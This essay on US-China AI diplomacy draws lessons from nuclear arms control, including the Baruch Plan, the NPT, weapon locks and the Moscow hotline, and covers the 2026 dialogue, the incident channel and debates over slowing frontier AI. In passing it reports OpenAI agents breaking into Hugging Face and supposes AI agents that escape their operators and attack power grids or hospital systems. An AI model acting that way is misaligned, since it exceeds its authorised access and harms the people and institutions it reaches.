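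### The Baruch Plan

The first offer grew out of a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants owned by governments, so they proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Any government caught doing such work itself would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to determine its intent.

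Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishments that no member could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stockpile only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss control. Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before it could check on the Soviet Union.

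Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse. The United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. At the end of the year a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

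Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from this episode for other technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's survival, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Some backers mainly want the other side to be blamed for rejecting the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy probably did harm, and describe the policy-making as closer to muddling through than to grand strategy.

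Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin would probably have rejected anything that kept him from having a bomb. But the proposal to remove the veto gave him an easy public argument against the plan. The AI treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoids that mistake by giving China the same veto as the United States, though this weakens inspections.

### What had changed by the 1960s

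The main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty was West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign any treaty that gave West Germans a part in controlling nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson let the proposal lapse. By late 1966 the two sides had roughly agreed on wording that barred nuclear powers from handing weapons to anyone but let American bombs stay in allied countries under American guard. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank, because some of the United States' European allies wanted to keep their own inspectorate. Negotiators filled in the article the following January.

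Historians often explain the agreement by the rough parity between the superpowers. By then each country could do the other terrible damage, and a treaty would no longer keep the Soviet Union from acquiring a technology it lacked. The arsenals were still far from equal, with about 31,000 American warheads in 1967 and about 8,000 Soviet ones.

Both governments also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and Moscow feared a German one. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), describe the result as collusion between the superpowers to keep others out. The treaty required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have, because both could go on building weapons.

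AI in 2026 falls between these two cases. China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only months behind, so Beijing does not face a monopoly as Stalin did. The two countries have less shared interest in limiting third parties' access than the superpowers had in the 1960s. Both governments would lose if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But Chinese companies gain customers and influence by publishing models that anyone can download, and American companies want to sell theirs almost everywhere.

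Agreements between rivals can also weaken over time. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty's expiry if Washington did too, but the two governments never formalised this. An AI agreement that depended on visits to data centres could weaken in the same way, with each government still claiming to comply.

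### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivals who cannot agree on limits may still want each other's technology to be safe. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. A rogue Soviet officer who fired a nuclear weapon would have endangered the United States too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

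Sharing the basic idea of a lock gave away very little, but later versions were built deep into the warhead, so explaining how to fit one might reveal how the warhead worked. The recipient would also have reason to fear a hidden switch that disabled its weapons. Much of the necessary skill is hard to write down, and people learn it by working together.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The United States shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007. It withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000. Ding argues that complex transfers need close working relations between scientists, which American and Russian laboratories had built. Contacts with Chinese laboratories were more limited, and they collapsed after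 a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs.

Ding's explanation is plausible, but Russia in the 1990s was also poor, fairly friendly and worried about losing control of its own nuclear material. Those conditions could have produced both the scientific contacts and the sharing, and four cases are too few to separate the causes.

A company can publish the idea behind a safety method at little risk, but showing a rival how to make it work may reveal how the company trains its models. Some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn the models into popular products.

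*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), examines which topics carry the least risk. It considers whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. By these criteria, work on ways of verifying an agreement and on shared protocols carries relatively little risk. For instance, two governments could agree on how to report an accident without discussing how any model works internally.

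Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains expert knowledge about building one. American nuclear laboratories have examined Anthropic's models for such dangers in a Top Secret setting since 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Even so, Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological misuse may be among the easiest subjects for early technical talks, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants those abilities to reach others. Officials could probably compare procedures and warning signs without revealing the test questions. Cyberattacks would be more awkward to discuss, because Washington accuses China of carrying them out against American infrastructure.

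### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise probably required little of either side, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because the diplomats who ran the talks had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them.

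China announced a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI as an outcome of Donald Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington issued no matching statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry and does not mention AI. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing.

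Chinese and American commentators read the summit differently. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. After Reuters reported in July that AI talks were planned, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared falling behind, according to Asia Times (2026).

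### The Washington agreement

The September agreement came out of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit, and the American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of these talks. It was the first under Trump, but officials from the two countries had met earlier in Geneva.

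In public the leaders sounded further apart. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi, standing beside him, called for keeping AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concludes that the administration's public stance did not fully match its private diplomacy.

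Both governments then published what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American version has the same two AI commitments in nearly the same words, which is the best evidence that both sides accepted them.

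The United States and China did not settle on a name for their dialogue. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese text uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter if someone later argued that an ordinary AI system was outside the agreement.

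A more immediate problem is that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notification would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Under the U.S.-China text, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

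### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It also reports that he opposed strong AI regulation that day, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) likewise describes a contrast between the two leaders' approaches. BigGo Finance is a minor outlet and may have translated the quotations back into English, so their exact wording is uncertain.

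Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He called an understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then said that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target is making a military decision, but that is hardly a major military action. The first version would therefore restrict autonomous weapons, which both countries are developing, while the second might not affect them at all.

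China's account confirms neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua's Chinese-language version adds that Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI when quoting Xi.

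| Meeting | In published official texts | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI, in China's account only | Discussion of guardrails |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel, in both accounts | American proposal to notify incidents affecting national security |
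| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for coordination on AI safety, in China's account | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions |

By China's count, the dialogue has met once, as part of the September trade talks. Neither Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session in November. There is no public sign that the promised exchange took place, unless the leaders' own conversation counts.

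The two governments also describe the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent spoke of greater transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That wording suggests Beijing hopes for technology and trade as well as safety.

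### The American dispute over pacing AI

American leaders disagree about whether their own companies should slow down, which affects what Washington could offer China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development and wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call.

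At the UN Security Council that month, Amodei suggested bringing in other countries in stages. Governments would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a worldwide alert system. This plan resembles the NPT more than the Baruch Plan, because the first step would mostly restrain third parties.

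*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published in November, proposes American legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman backed agreed limits of the kind their colleague Jakub Pachocki had proposed.

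*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Roytburg had similarly noted in September, about the executives' proposals, that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about how powerful it is.

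Sacks identifies a real danger in how such a law might be written. Lawmakers could reduce it by exempting smaller developers, as California did. But his objection is not evidence that the risks are exaggerated, and it would be unusual for Anthropic to try to protect its position through a law that let officials stop its own training.

A more serious difficulty is that delays could shrink the American lead over China. If American companies waited 90 days between generations of models and Chinese companies did not, two such waits could use up about six months of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would also have to wait for new ones. Still, American companies could delay alone only a few times before losing their lead, so a longer slowdown will eventually require China's agreement.

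### Whether talks buy a rival time

Sceptics of engagement argue that a weaker rival gains from talking because it can ask for concessions, discourage new restrictions and keep working in secret. The worry has a precedent, since the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it. The obvious concession for China to seek is looser American chip controls, which were among Xi's main aims in September.

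China has gained little of this kind from the talks so far. Neither government has paused any AI work because of them, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said afterwards that no chip better than Nvidia's H200 was available to Chinese buyers under licence. The argument about buying time would apply much more strongly to a freeze on training that one side could evade.

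Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, assesses the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures. The dialogue and the incident channel do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power or include verification or enforcement. They could still reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Lonergan finds that both governments worry about how AI could affect decisions about nuclear weapons, but notes that China also considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule. The two governments may both say "human control" but have different dangers in mind.

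The Cold War gives some support to this modest view. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the next year and used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain what their navies were doing. The line was cheap and helped prevent misunderstandings, though it did not slow the arms race.

China's record with such channels is less encouraging. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a reward for good relations, but Washington most wants to talk when relations are bad. A channel that works only in calm periods would be of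 little use in an emergency, such as an attack on a power grid by an AI agent.

Both governments also lack people who combine knowledge of AI with authority. Asia Society describes the American institute that tests frontier models as the government's largest source of expertise, but the institute cannot stop a release. The president listens to Bessent, who has only a small staff. In China, many agencies claim responsibility for AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable than a friendship between two leaders.

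The case for engagement is stronger at this level, because an incident channel requires little from either side and weakens neither side's defences. But it would not necessarily lead to limits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Signs of progress

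The easiest sign of agreement to recognise would be a published text on military AI with the same wording in English and Chinese. It would show which of Bessent's two phrases, "any military decisions" or "major military actions", was closer to what Xi accepted. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

To make the incident channel work, engineers and officials would then need to define a reportable incident, name people to be on duty at both ends, and hold regular drills. Operators of the Moscow line have sent test messages every hour since the 1960s. If a year passes without a definition or a drill, the channel is probably little more than a formal agreement.

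The best evidence of cooperation between rivals would be a report that embarrassed the government sending it. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent that then entered American hospital computers, and the Chinese government warned the United States before American investigators had traced the attack. That would be stronger evidence than several summits, because the Chinese government would have given up the chance to deny responsibility. The public might not hear of such a warning for years, though officials could publish the number of warnings without the details.

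Engagement would also have to continue during disputes between the two governments. The tariff truce expires in January 2027, and disagreements over chips, rare earths and Taiwan remain unresolved. If AI officials keep meeting through the next serious dispute, their talks will have held up better than the military talks did in 2022. The sceptics will have the better case if Beijing makes each session depend on access to chips, or if Washington cancels sessions to punish China over trade.
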